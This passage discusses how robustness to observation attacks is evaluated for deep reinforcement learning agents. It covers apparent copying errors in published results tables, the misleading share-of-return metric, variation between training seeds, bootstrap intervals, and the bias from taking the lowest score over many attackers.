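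In the third example, from electricity grids, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trained DQN-type agents without attacks, with FGSM or with PGD. It tested each robust agent for 50 episodes without an attack, under FGSM and under PGD. PGD-trained agents preserved their estimated action values about twice as well as FGSM-trained ones when each faced the type of attack it had not trained with. Surprisingly, the agent that trained without attacks learned more slowly and earned the least during training. The paper suggests that attacks encourage exploration. An unlucky training run could produce the same result, and more test episodes would not distinguish between the two explanations.

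### Scores carried over from earlier papers

Many results tables include both new agents and agents reused from earlier papers. Oikarinen and colleagues could not run their own attacks on an imitation-learning method because its code and models were not public, so they copied its scores. The WocaR-RL paper reports the same average returns for ordinary PPO as the ATLA paper on all four robots, both without an attack and under random noise, MAD, RS and SA-RL. Reusing an agent saves computing time and keeps the baseline fixed. But a copied score also keeps the weaknesses of the old attack, and copying can introduce errors.

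SA-PPO's results on Walker2d seem to contain such an error. The averages under MAD and SA-RL are the same in both papers, but the standard deviation fell from 1,789 to 689 for MAD and from 1,136 to 336 for SA-RL. A reader of the later table would calculate a standard error of 48 for SA-RL instead of about 160.

The WocaR-RL paper may have tested the RADIAL agent on Walker2d with a larger attack budget than the 0.05 it lists, which would have made the agent look less robust than its competitors. The agent has the same nominal return, 5,251, as in the original RADIAL paper, where it trained with a budget of 0.075. Training with a larger budget would normally help in a test at 0.05. However, its listed return under the MAD attack is 4,494, close to the 4,475 that Oikarinen and colleagues measured at 0.075. Their results at 0.0375 and 0.075 suggest a return of about 4,900 at 0.05.

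In the WocaR-RL paper's Atari results, SA-DQN's nominal return of 44,638 on RoadRunner matches that of the 2020 SA-DQN agent trained with output bounds, while its 1,245 on BankHeist matches that of the 2020 agent trained with gradient search. If these figures were copied from the 2020 results, the SA-DQN row combines two versions of the method, and the drop from nominal to attacked return may compare different agents. Both 2020 versions were also trained for a perturbation budget of 1/255, while the WocaR-RL paper's main comparison uses 3/255.

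Errors of this kind can also occur within one paper. In the DDPG results of Zhang and colleagues, ordinary agents and agents trained with attacks on half their steps have identical mean nominal returns and standard deviations on all five tasks. Separately trained agents would not match so exactly, so at least one row is almost certainly wrong. Any calculation of lost return that used that row would also be wrong.

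### Return under attack or share kept

Suppose an attack reduces agent A's return from 6,000 to 3,000 and agent B's from 4,000 to 2,800. Ranking the agents by the share of nominal return they keep puts B first, with 70% against A's 50%, although A has the higher return both with and without the attack.

This happens in results published by Andam and colleagues. In each pair below, the first agent earns more reward in both conditions, but the second keeps a larger share of its reward.

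| Robot | Agent | Nominal | Lowest attacked | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 | 83% |
| | Critic + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 96% |
| | RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 99% |
| Hopper | SA | 3,555 | 1,129 | 32% |
| | RaC-SA | 2,276 | 1,074 | 47% |

The share of nominal return an agent keeps under attack measures how much its performance depends on correct observations, which helps researchers understand why it fails. It is a poor way to choose an agent because, like AUC-ε and Korkmaz's impact score, it favours agents with low nominal returns. For example, the strongest SA penalty tried in the ATLA paper produced a nominal return of only 1,436 on Hopper.

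The share also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If a task gave every agent an extra 1,000 reward per episode, agent A's share would rise from 50% to 57% without any change in its behaviour. When returns can be negative, as on HalfCheetah and Ant, the share may be meaningless.

If one agent is better under attack and the other without one, the choice depends on how often attacks happen. If a fraction p of episodes are attacked, an agent's average return is

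(1 − p) · nominal return + p · attacked return.

On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial gets a return of 5,903 without an attack and 3,728 under the strongest one, while RaC-SA gets 4,983 and 4,802. RaC-Radial is the better choice if fewer than about 46% of episodes are attacked. Few attackers would strike that often, so RaC-Radial might well be the one to use despite its lower robustness score. Papers should report both returns so that readers can do this calculation.

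### Victims, attackers and episodes

Researchers knew that chance affects reinforcement learning results before most of these papers appeared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different random seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked like results from two algorithms. Different published implementations of the same algorithm also gave different results.

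Robustness tests have three sources of random variation:

- The victim's training seed determines which agent a method produces.
- The attacker's seed affects how damaging an attack the search finds.
- The test episodes differ in their starting positions and in any randomness in the environment or the policy.

More episodes reduce only the last of these. If each of n victims plays E episodes under a fixed type of attack, the standard error of the method's average score is roughly

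√(σ_v²/n + σ_e²/(nE)),

where σ_v is the standard deviation between victims and σ_e the standard deviation between one victim's episodes. With σ_v = 800 and σ_e = 1,500, testing one agent for 50 episodes gives a standard error of 828. Increasing this to 1,000 episodes only lowers it to 801. Testing five agents for 50 episodes each lowers it to 370, with a quarter as many episodes.

Results for ordinary PPO on Walker2d suggest that variation between victims can be this large. Under MAD at a budget of 0.05, Zhang and colleagues' 2020 agent scored 4,469, while the one in the ATLA paper scored 2,869. The difference is nearly eight times its standard error from test episodes, so it must come from the agents or the test setup. Oikarinen and colleagues' ordinary agent scored only 1,969 at the smaller budget of 0.0375. On Hopper, by contrast, the ordinary agents in all three papers scored between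 1,410 and 1,524 under MAD at 0.075.

The 2020 ordinary agent on Walker2d even did better under MAD than the ATLA paper's SA-PPO agent, which scored 3,668. The SA penalty may still have an effect. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with and without it on each robot, and the robust agents had higher median and quartile returns under the strongest attack. That is much better evidence than a comparison of two agents, however many episodes each one plays.

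Averaging over attacker seeds makes a victim look more robust than it is when some searches fail, so a tester should keep the strongest attacker for each victim and then average the results over victims. The spread between attacker seeds is still worth reporting, because if two of three searches with the same settings fail, all three may well have missed a stronger attack.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

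In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed that rankings based on a few runs were often unreliable. They recommended reporting an interval with every score and summarising runs with the interquartile mean (IQM).

Suppose eight agents trained by one method have attacked returns of 200, 900, 3,000, 3,200, 3,400, 3,600, 4,000 and 4,900. Their mean is 2,900, and their interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle four, is 3,300. The IQM leaves out the two agents that failed, so it would be sensible to list each agent's return as well.

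A bootstrap interval shows how much the summary might change with different runs. A program draws eight returns at random from the eight above, allowing repeats, and calculates their IQM. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these IQMs form the interval. With several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues draw runs separately within each task, so every task stays in the sample.

The bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. With one agent from each of three runs, the chance that a resample contains only the worst agent is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the mean runs from the worst agent's score to the best agent's. That range contains the method's true median only 75% of the time.

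To compare methods, the program should resample whole agents together with their attack results, rather than individual episodes. Andam and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the IQM but compute it over 1,000 test episodes of a single agent. The "20 seeds" in their evaluation are test seeds with 50 episodes each; they trained with three seeds per setting. A bootstrap over the test episodes would estimate how precisely they measured that agent, but not how much a newly trained agent would differ.

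### The lowest of many noisy scores

Taking the lowest score over many attackers biases the result downward, even if all of them are equally strong. With K such attackers, a standard deviation of σ between episodes and E episodes each, the lowest average is typically

c(K) · σ/√E

below the true value, where c(K) grows slowly with the number of attackers. The table shows the size of the bias for σ = 1,500, assuming normally distributed averages.

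| Attackers | c(K) | Bias with 50 episodes each | Bias with 1,000 episodes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 430 | 97 |
| 230 | 2.8 | 590 | 132 |
| 2,328 | 3.5 | 740 | 165 |

With 50 episodes per attacker, an agent tested against 2,328 attackers would score about 300 lower than the same agent tested against 30, even though none of the extra attackers is stronger. A reader could easily mistake this drop for evidence that the larger search found a stronger attacker. The bias is greater for agents whose returns vary more between episodes, so it can change how agents rank within one paper.

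These figures are close to the maximum for normally distributed averages. The bias will be small if one attacker is clearly stronger than the rest, because that attacker will usually be the one selected.

Retesting the chosen attacker on fresh episodes removes this bias. Reporting only the best of many trained agents introduces another bias, which retesting can't remove because that agent may have come from an unusually good training run. To find out how well the method usually works, researchers have to train new agents with the same settings and report the results for all of them.
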